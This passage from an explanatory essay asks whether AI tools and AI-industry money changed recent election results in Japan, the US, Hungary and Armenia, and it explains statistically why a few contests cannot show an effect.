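Software probably helped Team Mirai do work that would otherwise have needed more staff. But the software was also part of the party's appeal, since the party campaigned on using technology to improve government. Some voters may have liked that idea without ever using the tools. Both results also came through proportional representation, which lets a party win seats with a small share of the vote. In the same February election, the governing Liberal Democratic Party won more than two thirds of the seats, so Team Mirai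 gained seats in parliament but little power over its decisions.

### AI as an issue in the US midterms

AI was also a campaign issue in the November 2026 US midterms. Leading the Future, a group funded by AI investors and executives, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor more regulation.

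This is more a test of concentrated money against public opinion than of AI as a campaign tool, because the groups could have spent the same money on television ads written entirely by people. The companies behind the groups are in much the same position as the ten firms in the earlier example.

The contest is hard to interpret even as a test of money's influence. AI companies helped fund both sides, and a voter who chose an industry-backed candidate might have done so because of taxes or immigration.

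### Why a few elections can't settle the question

None of the national contests was close between the top two parties. Tisza beat Fidesz by 19.5 points, and Civil Contract beat Strong Armenia by 26.6. If AI had moved two percent of voters from one side to the other, it would have changed the margin by four points but not the winner. An effect of that size would be large for political advertising and could decide a closer election.

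Two defeats for the side with the most conspicuous AI content could also be a coincidence. If AI made no difference and each side had an even chance, that side would lose both elections one time in four. Detecting a rise in a side's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent would require about 1,600 elections in which it used AI and another 1,600 in which it didn't.

These elections are also a biased sample, because journalists and researchers write about contests with shocking videos, foreign interference or surprising winners, and rarely investigate a council race where one candidate used a chatbot to schedule volunteers. They also notice propaganda more easily than translation, data analysis or internal planning. The Hungarian election is therefore better evidence about AI videos than about other ways a campaign might use AI.

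Parties could produce much better evidence themselves. Suppose a large party gave AI tools to a random half of its 800 candidates in local elections. If earlier results predicted each candidate's vote share with a typical error of about five points, the party could probably detect an average gain of one point. It could also test whether the tools helped challengers more than incumbents, but would need more candidates to measure that difference precisely.

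Even that experiment would leave out the contests where small groups have the best chance. Elections are decided by counting votes, so they protect majorities more than rulemaking does. A group too small to win a seat in Hungary or Armenia could still influence a decision made by a dozen officials, such as the one on Southern California's heater rules.
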